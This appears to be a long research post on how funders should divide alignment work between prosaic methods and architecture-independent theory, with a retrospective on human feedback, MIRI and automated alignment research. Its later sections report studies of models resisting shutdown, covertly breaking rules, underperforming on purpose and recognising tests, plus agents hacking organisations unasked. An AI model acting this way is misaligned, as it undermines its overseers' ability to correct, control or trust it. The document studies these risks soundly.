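Byrnes also argues that language models are not AGI, because their book knowledge hides large gaps in planning and acting on their own over long periods. Those gaps have narrowed, but the program translation that Genewein and colleagues reported had a clear specification, so it doesn't show that a model could run a project whose goals change. If closing the remaining gaps takes a new design, that design may appear with little warning, and alignment work done beforehand would be especially valuable.

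His own work shows that returns can diminish within a hedge. In *My AGI safety research*, he says he began 2025 with a new sketch of how the brain might produce drives such as compassion and norm-following. He expected further neuroscience to add less, so he spent the year applying what he already knew to alignment.

A funder should record such a bet separately from a hedge across all architectures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is not prosaic, and general theory has a 10% chance of helping with whatever the new design is. Theory then has a 2% chance of being useful as a hedge. If half of the 20% is brain-like AI, and research on brain-like AI has a 30% chance of helping there, that research has a 3% chance of being useful. On these figures it is the better investment, even though it doesn't help in the other half of cases. If brain-like AI makes up less than a third of the 20%, general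 theory is better.

### Arguments for a small hedge

Short timelines not only make prosaic AI more likely but also leave theorists less time to prepare for anything else.

Prosaic researchers can also test their ideas. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* agrees that the field is not on track, since current techniques rely on human supervision and models will become too capable for people to supervise. But it treats alignment as a solvable machine learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models improve. An experimenter may find out within a week that an idea doesn't work, while a theorist who assumes no architecture can spend years on a result before learning that it doesn't apply.

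Perhaps the best argument for a small hedge is that people may not need to do the theory themselves. If researchers can align current systems well enough to rely on them as assistants, those systems could work out how to align later designs. Christiano relies on the same idea in aiming to align AI that would help align the next AI. A funder who believes this will happen soon should hesitate to pay for ten years of human theory work that machines may be able to do in one year.

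### How time pressure changes the share

Let c be the chance that theory matures in time for the case in which AI is not prosaic. With an 80% chance of prosaic AI, the logarithmic rule gives

hedge share = 0.2c / (0.8 + 0.2c)

If c is 25%, the hedge gets 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. If help from AI raises c to 75%, the hedge gets 0.15/0.95, or about 16%.

A figure like 25% could come from a forecast like Wentworth's. According to The Bayesian Conspiracy's *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), he thought there were better than even odds that people could align AI in 10 to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. Someone who gives the theory a 50% chance of being ready by 2035, and AI a 50% chance of arriving after that, gets a 25% chance of both.

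This calculation uses the timeline for AI in general, but the hedge is for non-prosaic AI, which will probably arrive later. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2035, and that 95% of early AI and 65% of late AI is prosaic. The overall chance of prosaic AI is still 80%, but 17.5 of the 20 percentage points for non-prosaic AI fall after 2035. This raises the chance that theory is ready to 0.875 × 0.5, or 44%, and the hedge gets 10%. But if an hour of work matters three times as much when AI arrives early, the hedge's share falls to about 5%.

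The formula also assumes that prosaic work will certainly be ready. If prosaic work has only a 50% chance of being ready, and theory has a 25% chance, the hedge gets 11%. AI assistance then increases the hedge only if it improves theory's chance by a larger factor than prosaic work's. For example, if assistance raises theory's chance from 25% to 35% but prosaic work's from 50% to 90%, the hedge falls from 11% to 9%.

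### What automated research can already do

Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate. According to Reed's summary of their interview, models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs.

There is strong evidence that language models can also find proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and on 6 October it released 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computation. They report that OpenAI claims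 full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. If all the claimed full solutions are correct, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

Mathematicians are still checking the results. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

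More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already protested the companies' methods. They warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. This is a practical worry in alignment because a designer who doesn't understand a proof may not notice when a system stops meeting the proof's assumptions.

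The model started from a stated problem each time, but alignment theorists often don't have one, as Taylor found with AAMLS. Garrabrant and colleagues had to find a criterion for good reasoning before they could prove an algorithm met it. A model might now find such a proof quickly once someone had written down the criterion. Resolution, which plans to rely heavily on automated research, says choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It also says models are still worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove.

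### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI on alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to choose their next attempt. They could continue for up to 48 hours.

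On all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers paid 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their ideas and the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

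Chen and colleagues then tested whether human direction helped. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. In both groups, however, people had already chosen the fault and the benchmarks, and the agents had read the same human research, so the result doesn't show that agents can find the right question without people. In a test on sycophancy, removing the literature review reduced the agents' score from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement, though the researchers did only one run of each kind. The agents also stayed close to what they read, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach.

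The experiment is much better evidence that automation can speed up prosaic research than that it can speed up theory. Every system the agents repaired was a language model, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. If automation improves only this kind of work, the hedge's share of total effort falls under the formula.

The hedge's share of human researchers could grow even if its share of total effort does not. Suppose the field has 600 researchers, and AI does as much prosaic work as another 600 would, but no theory. A hedge with 6% of the total effort would then need 72 people, or 12% of the human researchers. Those who move would be leaving work that AI can do cheaply, and some should go to hard prosaic problems without benchmarks instead of to theory.

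### The limit set by finding the right question

A simple model illustrates how much speeding up proofs could help. Suppose theory would take 15 years without AI, and the chance that non-prosaic AI has still not arrived after t years is 0.25^(t/15). Theory then has a 25% chance of being ready in time, as before. Now suppose AI makes every part of this work ten times faster except finding the right questions.

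| Part of the 15 years spent finding questions | Years needed with AI | Chance theory is ready | Hedge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 | 77% | 16% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 68% | 14% |
| 40% | 6.9 | 53% | 12% |
| 60% | 9.6 | 41% | 9% |

To reach a 75% chance, the whole programme has to take about three years. If finding questions takes more than about a fifth of the original time, the programme would take too long even if proofs were instant. For research meant to clear up confusion about agency, I expect finding questions to take at least 40% of that time, so a hedge of 9–12% seems more realistic than 16% under these assumptions.

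Even that may be too high, because AI also speeds up research on making AI more capable. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) points out that researchers learn fastest when they can try something, see the result and adjust. In alignment, the most direct test of a dangerous system would be to let it act freely, which nobody can safely do. If AI also halved the time until non-prosaic AI arrived, the 68% in the table would fall to 46% and the hedge's share would drop from 14% to 10%.

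A funder who wants the theory at all should start now by supporting the people who find questions, because they take years to train. Money for proofs may buy much more in a year or two, when models are better and cheaper.

### Who would judge the theory

Leaving theory to future AI works only if somebody can tell whether the AI's theory is right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI argue that people may fail at this even if the AI is not trying to deceive them. The researchers are most concerned about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one.

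They expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so their papers may all be wrong in the same way.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a new AI is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds and treats each paper as independent evidence that halves the odds of scheming. After ten papers, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 5%. The reviewer would have underestimated the danger about fiftyfold, even if the reasoning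 within each paper was sound.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic. He thinks people can evaluate experimental alignment research much as they evaluate ordinary science, which they have done fairly well. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people can often check it only by thinking about it. But he expects automated experimenters to help a great deal by testing and improving the AI systems that do the conceptual work.

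Resolution says that theory is easier to check than experiments and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". This is true for checking whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but Lean can't check whether the theorem applies to a real AI. Resolution accepts this limit, since it expects its proofs to concern simplified cases and wants experiments alongside them.

Even a funder who expects AI to do nearly all the theory has a reason to keep some human theorists, because judges are needed. This need sets a minimum number of people rather than a percentage of the field. Judges probably have to do research to stay competent, and six of them in one place would match the critical mass that Kenna and Berche found in applied mathematics. In 2025, the eight people at agent foundations organisations were split among three organisations.

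### Who pays for theory in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, called for work on deep learning in 2021 and is now the largest new source of money for theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is about 20 times Open Philanthropy's largest award to MIRI. Resolution, which launched as Sequent, brings together researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years.

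Less than half of this money is for the hedge, because much of Resolution's research concerns neural networks. Resolution also wants to prove that, under certain assumptions about the training process, some training methods would reliably produce safe behaviour with enough time and data. It lists five areas of interest, and agent foundations is part of one of them, game theory. If each area received a fifth of the staff and everyone in game theory did method-independent work, Resolution would add 8 to 16 people to the hedge, at least doubling the number who worked at agent foundations organisations in 2025.

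**The Alignment Project** is a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total had reached £27 million by the first awards in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants competed for the 60 awards, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

The fund is not committed to any architecture. One award went to economists who study how rules and incentives could help control AI, and much of that work might apply to any design. Another went to physicists who want to make neural network training more predictable and will test a change to the transformer. A planner would have to classify all 60 projects to find out how much of the £27 million supports the hedge.

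The fund's future is uncertain. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round, which UK AISI expected to open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Irving and other members of the team that ran the fund have left for Resolution, so some of the apparent growth in support for theory comes from people moving from one funder to another.

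LawZero, a non-profit founded by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, received one of the 60 awards for its system Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning. The developers train the checker to act as little like an agent as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or pursue hidden aims. The system also tracks where its web data came from and how far to trust it. Its design differs from that of today's chatbots, but it still learns from data and uses language, so it belongs to the prosaic bet under the broad definition of current methods.

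**Safeguarded AI** is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that also contributes to the Alignment Project. Its central idea is to accept an AI's proposed action only if there is a proof that the action is safe within a mathematical model of the surroundings. The proof concerns the action, so the AI could have any architecture. The approach therefore suits the hedge better than LawZero's, but it depends on someone building a mathematical model that leaves out nothing important.

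With this much money available, a shortage of people may limit theory more than a shortage of funds. Resolution says that too few experienced researchers are available to found new organisations, and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It does not plan to hire early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring. A funder who wants a larger hedge may therefore do more by paying experienced theorists to train newcomers than by making another large grant that competes for the same few people.

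## Judging the earlier splits with hindsight

Whether a split was reasonable depends on the evidence planners had when they chose it, so a reasonable split can still turn out badly. Neural networks have gone much further since 2016 than most people expected, which makes the effort that MIRI and others put into anything else look wasted, but that outcome alone doesn't show that their choices were unreasonable at the time.

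Suppose a funder in 2016 has ten researchers to divide, and returns follow the square-root curve. If n of them work on the bet that turns out to be needed, their work is worth √n, and the others' work is worth nothing.

| Split (prosaic / hedge) | Value if current methods win | Value if something else wins | Average at 70% odds | Average at 95% odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 3.16 | 0 | 2.21 | 3.00 |
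| 8 / 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.40 | 2.76 |

If the evidence supports a 70% chance that current methods will win, the funder should hedge. That choice is still correct if current methods do win, though the two theorists then contribute nothing and the funder ends up with about a tenth less than it could have had. At a 95% chance, the same split would be a mistake, even if something else won and the theorists turned out to be essential. The break-even point is about 81%, so on these assumptions a critic of the hedge has to show that the evidence in 2016 supported a higher probability.

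The outcome is some evidence of who judged the odds well. If one planner gave current methods an 80% chance of success and another gave them 20%, the first planner considered success four times as likely. If the methods succeed, that is a reason to trust the first planner more next time, but it would be only one event, and transformative AI has not arrived yet.

MIRI's 2016 decision to assign half its team to systems like those that existed then looks reasonable by this standard. Its 2017 bet on a replacement for gradient descent is harder to defend, regardless of the outcome. MIRI had already raised its own estimate of the chance that advanced AI would resemble current systems, and it knew the bet could succeed only if companies in a race adopted its method. The best defence of the bet is that MIRI considered every alternative nearly hopeless, in which case even a very small chance of success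 might have been the best available.

### What came of learning from human preferences

In 2017 researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. By 2022 OpenAI was using it to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. People first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. OpenAI fitted a reward predictor to the rankings, much as in the 2017 experiment, and trained the model to score well on it. Human judges preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

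ChatGPT followed later that year. *What just happened?* traces it to InstructGPT and to WebGPT, a model that looked things up online. Some researchers justified WebGPT as a way of making models more honest. Someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". DeepMind used human feedback in its chatbot Sparrow, and Anthropic used it in its first assistants. No other alignment research of the period influenced the systems people use nearly as much.

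Its contribution to safety is harder to judge. Christiano and others saw human feedback as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, for example by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Ngo thinks the next step more or less never happened, and that Anthropic instead had AI do more and more of the checking. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising such systems, defends studying plain human feedback first. He argues that if debate had seemed to work before anyone had done so, researchers could not have told whether the debate was helping or only the human judgements that came with it.

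### Whether it also sped up AI

Christiano argued in a retrospective that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's success. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. *What just happened?* responds with the InstructGPT comparison, and Ngo reads the underlying paper as showing that the larger model had already learned from example answers. But Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out to him that the smaller model probably overfitted to the judges, because it was trained on their preferences.

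A competitor's testimony is more persuasive. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, expected human feedback to fail on Sparrow because the method seemed too easy. He later concluded that nobody could have built a real chatbot without it. Human feedback probably did make useful assistants arrive sooner, though nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner.

Ngo disputes the common defence that another company would have done the same thing. He replies that the most likely companies also employed researchers who said they were working on safety and made the same excuse. If they had all held back, the delay might have been considerable.

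Christiano's other defence is that if researchers avoid human feedback, people will underestimate what AI can do, and progress will be more abrupt when they find out. He would also rather see transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because cheap training leaves room for a sudden increase in spending. This argument holds only if something, such as the supply of chips, limits progress later. Ngo objects that safety researchers have used it to justify speeding up one input after another, each time assuming that a different input would be the limit. He adds that many of them, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself very quickly through software alone. If it can, slow growth in hardware would not give much protection.

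Any acceleration also left less time for the hedge. In the earlier example where theory needs 15 years and has a 25% chance of being ready, shortening the time until AI arrives by a tenth lowers that chance to about 21%. None of the earlier formulas for dividing effort include this effect. They assume that prosaic work is at worst useless in the other scenario, but it might do harm there.

Ngo isn't confident that faster progress was bad for the world. He complains that people who said they wanted to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the opposite, and that the field has not held them to account.

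### What came of the method-independent results

Logical induction helped MIRI win a larger grant in 2017, but its other visible effects so far have been on theory. Two ideas that were less mathematical influenced experiments much more.

The first was corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build this into an agent that maximises some measure of success. Such an agent usually achieves less when it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the off button. If its designers reward it for shutting down, it may have a reason to get the button pressed. The researchers tried balancing the rewards so that the agent would do equally well either way, but then it also had no reason to keep the button working. None of their proposals met all their requirements.

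Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) later looked for the same behaviour in language models, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave 13 models simple problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before the work was finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to. The rates varied a lot with the instruction's wording and placement, so they are poor evidence of a stable preference for staying on.

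The second idea came from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). Training selects a system for scoring well on one goal, but the system it produces may pursue another. For instance, evolution selected humans for having children, but humans invented contraception. If a system with a different goal understood that it was in training and expected training to end, it would have a reason to behave well until then. The argument covers any process that searches for high-scoring systems, so it doesn't depend on neural networks.

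Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested for related behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 environments that differed from the training data. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after the researchers trained it to reason about a written policy against such behaviour before acting.

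But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model getting better at recognising tests. The 2019 paper explained why this would be a problem years before anyone could measure it. The experiment doesn't show that o3 had a lasting hidden goal, since a model can break a rule on one task without having one.

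Both ideas became useful once researchers had capable neural networks to test, because the ideas gave them something specific to look for. This was the scenario in which method-independent research was supposed to help least. A planner in 2016 who valued such research only as insurance against a new architecture would have undervalued this part of it.

### Dewey's test nine years later

This does not vindicate HRAD, the part of MIRI's research that Dewey gave a 10% chance of significantly helping. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, he listed corrigibility among MIRI's topics outside HRAD and noted that prominent researchers already supported it. He took this as a sign that AI researchers were not ignoring everything MIRI did. His judgement of the relative promise of MIRI's topics has held up well.

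Dewey's test was whether complete axiomatic descriptions had helped anyone build or repair a real AI system, and in 2017 he knew of no case. He reasoned that if HRAD was going to apply to advanced AI, some early results should already apply to existing systems, especially if advanced systems turned out to be similar. The test is more demanding now than in 2017 because that similarity has held so far, with the most capable systems still being neural networks, and researchers have had nine years to apply HRAD to them.

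There is still no clear example. Ngo has every reason to cite one, but he defends agent foundations by pointing to promising theoretical progress and to earlier sciences in which simple laws explained what had looked messy. One early contributor, whose result is credited in a well-known paper on cooperation between programs, went further than the critics, saying he loved the subject but didn't think it had much connection to the AI that companies are building.

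Singular learning theory comes closest to passing, because it makes mathematical predictions about real networks. But it is not a theory of how an ideal agent should reason, so it should not count as a success for HRAD.

Dewey gave a reason not to rely too heavily on researchers' lack of interest. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed this to poor communication and social barriers. For HRAD, he could not point to a comparable group of experts who had studied the work closely and been convinced, and that is still the main gap in the case for it.

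Dewey also expected some early warning if the lack of theory was dangerous. AI agents have since hacked real organisations without anyone asking them to. This is an early failure, but it would count in favour of HRAD only if someone traced it to a gap in the theory of reasoning, since poor training or weak security could explain it just as well.

### How participants judge the period

Ngo accepts that Christiano was right about the odds, since neural networks have brought AGI much closer without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, but he thinks Christiano's forecast was better than his research strategy. One commenter, who thought events had vindicated Christiano, listed the technical work she found most solid, including singular learning theory and a theory of agents based on causal diagrams. Ngo replied that none of it was prosaic alignment. They disagree partly about labels,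 since singular learning theory counts as prosaic if research is sorted by architecture.

Ngo is most critical of Open Philanthropy. MIRI had seen the danger long before others, and he thinks a funder looking for rare, large successes should have given it more money than it could use. Yudkowsky has also called it a huge mistake not to spend more on alignment while the field was small and unproven, and said that later money could not repair the damage.

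But seeing a problem early is only modest evidence of being able to solve it. MIRI also raised far more in 2017 than it managed to spend, so a larger grant that year would probably have gone into its reserves. Wei Dai objects that more money for MIRI would have funded a small team's attempt to build a superintelligent AI, which he considers a terrible plan. Ngo answers that the first step of that plan was to solve the theory, so nothing dangerous would follow if the theory failed. Ngo seems right about this, since MIRI's largest project failed without doing any obvious harm.

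We can't confidently say the same of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Donors had pledged $1 billion, which would have made the grant about 3% of the total. Ngo cites a TechCrunch report that only $133 million of donations arrived, in which case Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth. It could not have known the final figure in 2017, but it was negotiating for a board seat, so it was well placed to ask how much of the pledge had been paid. Donors who expect to provide a small share of a project's funding should check what would happen if the others don't pay.

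Former Open Philanthropy staff have published less about how they now see these decisions. Karnofsky did explain that he dismissed MIRI's warnings when he first heard them in 2007, mainly because nobody with relevant-seeming expertise had endorsed MIRI. According to *What just happened?*, neither he nor Yudkowsky has written a full account of his own part in the period. Irving came closer to giving one when he left industry for the British government. He thought the safety benefits of work inside AI companies often outweighed the risk of speeding up AI, but he found it uncomfortable to live with those arguments day to day.

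Marks is willing to accept that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if they turned out badly. He also wants the benefits counted. Current models could do a great deal of damage and mostly don't, and they reason in ordinary language that people can monitor. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than he expected but thinks most of that was luck. Neither can prove his case without a good estimate of what AI would look like today if the prosaic research hadn't been done.

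Retrospectives also miss people who chose not to publish. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, says that in early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group kept these ideas private and continued working on theory. He says it got almost no credit for this and had trouble raising money and keeping staff. A history based on published results will make the people who published look more important, for better or worse, than those who held back.

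Opinions about what remains to be done have moved in opposite directions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. The article disputes their optimism. Ngo fears a repeat of the past, and *did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him listing automated alignment researchers among the field's current mistakes, because building them is so close to building more capable AI.

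### Why the field did not move sooner

The delay was longer at MIRI than elsewhere. Even in 2016–17, at least two-thirds of technical safety researchers were probably not doing method-independent work. Many of them took several more years to turn from deep learning in general to language models, so there are two delays to explain.

One explanation is that the uncertainty was reasonable. DeepMind had money, computers and some of the world's best machine learning researchers, but paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. Its leaders expected AGI to need experience of a physical or simulated world. *What just happened?* describes a 2019 talk there in which Jan Leike argued that AGI might be about six years away, and says that almost nobody except Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, was sympathetic. Leike was right that progress would be fast, but AGI didn't arrive when he thought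 it might. Well-informed people disagreed widely, and even those who came closest were wrong about the date, so it is hard to call the others unreasonable.

Deference probably also contributed, though it did not always favour theory. Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to be so important, so researchers who trusted him had less reason to study them. But Open Philanthropy deferred to machine learning experts, which pushed its funding towards deep learning. As an example of social pressure, Ngo says he once voted down a post criticising the field's silence about AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. His example is evidence about willingness to criticise, but only indirect evidence about beliefs on architecture.

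The skills of the people already in the field mattered most at MIRI, where mathematicians struggled with problems that may have needed experiments. Hiring did not quickly fix this. DeepMind's safety team hired mainly people without a traditional machine learning background, because few people who had one took AGI seriously. Even specialists could find neural networks hard to work with. Rif Saurous, a graduate student at MIT around 2000, remembers his laboratory admiring Yann LeCun's results but failing to reproduce them. The group went back to methods that were easier to train and had better theory.

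Lack of access to large models explains little before about 2019. The backflip experiment did not need a giant model, and the theoretical work in AAMLS needed none. Lack of access explains much more after that. OpenAI prepared to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors, far more than a university or non-profit could afford. When Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, he knew of unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Anthropic wrote in its first paper that researchers used to have an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because no general and highly capable AI was available to study. This was true, though it was also a convenient argument for a company that wanted to build such systems.

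These explanations predict different things about who moved and when:

| Explanation | What should have happened if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Reasonable uncertainty | People gave mixed odds in private and changed their plans soon after surprising results |
| Deference | Opinions moved after a respected person's did, even when there was no new result |
| Skills | Newcomers trained in machine learning chose deep learning while established theorists stayed where they were |
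| Lack of access | Researchers with similar views and training moved sooner if they worked where the large models were |

The headcounts fit the third row best, because newcomers account for most of the change and few theorists switched. They also fit the first row, since people who arrived later had seen more evidence. Old grant and job applications could distinguish the two explanations, because they record what each applicant wanted to study, when they applied and what training they had. They also include rejected applicants.
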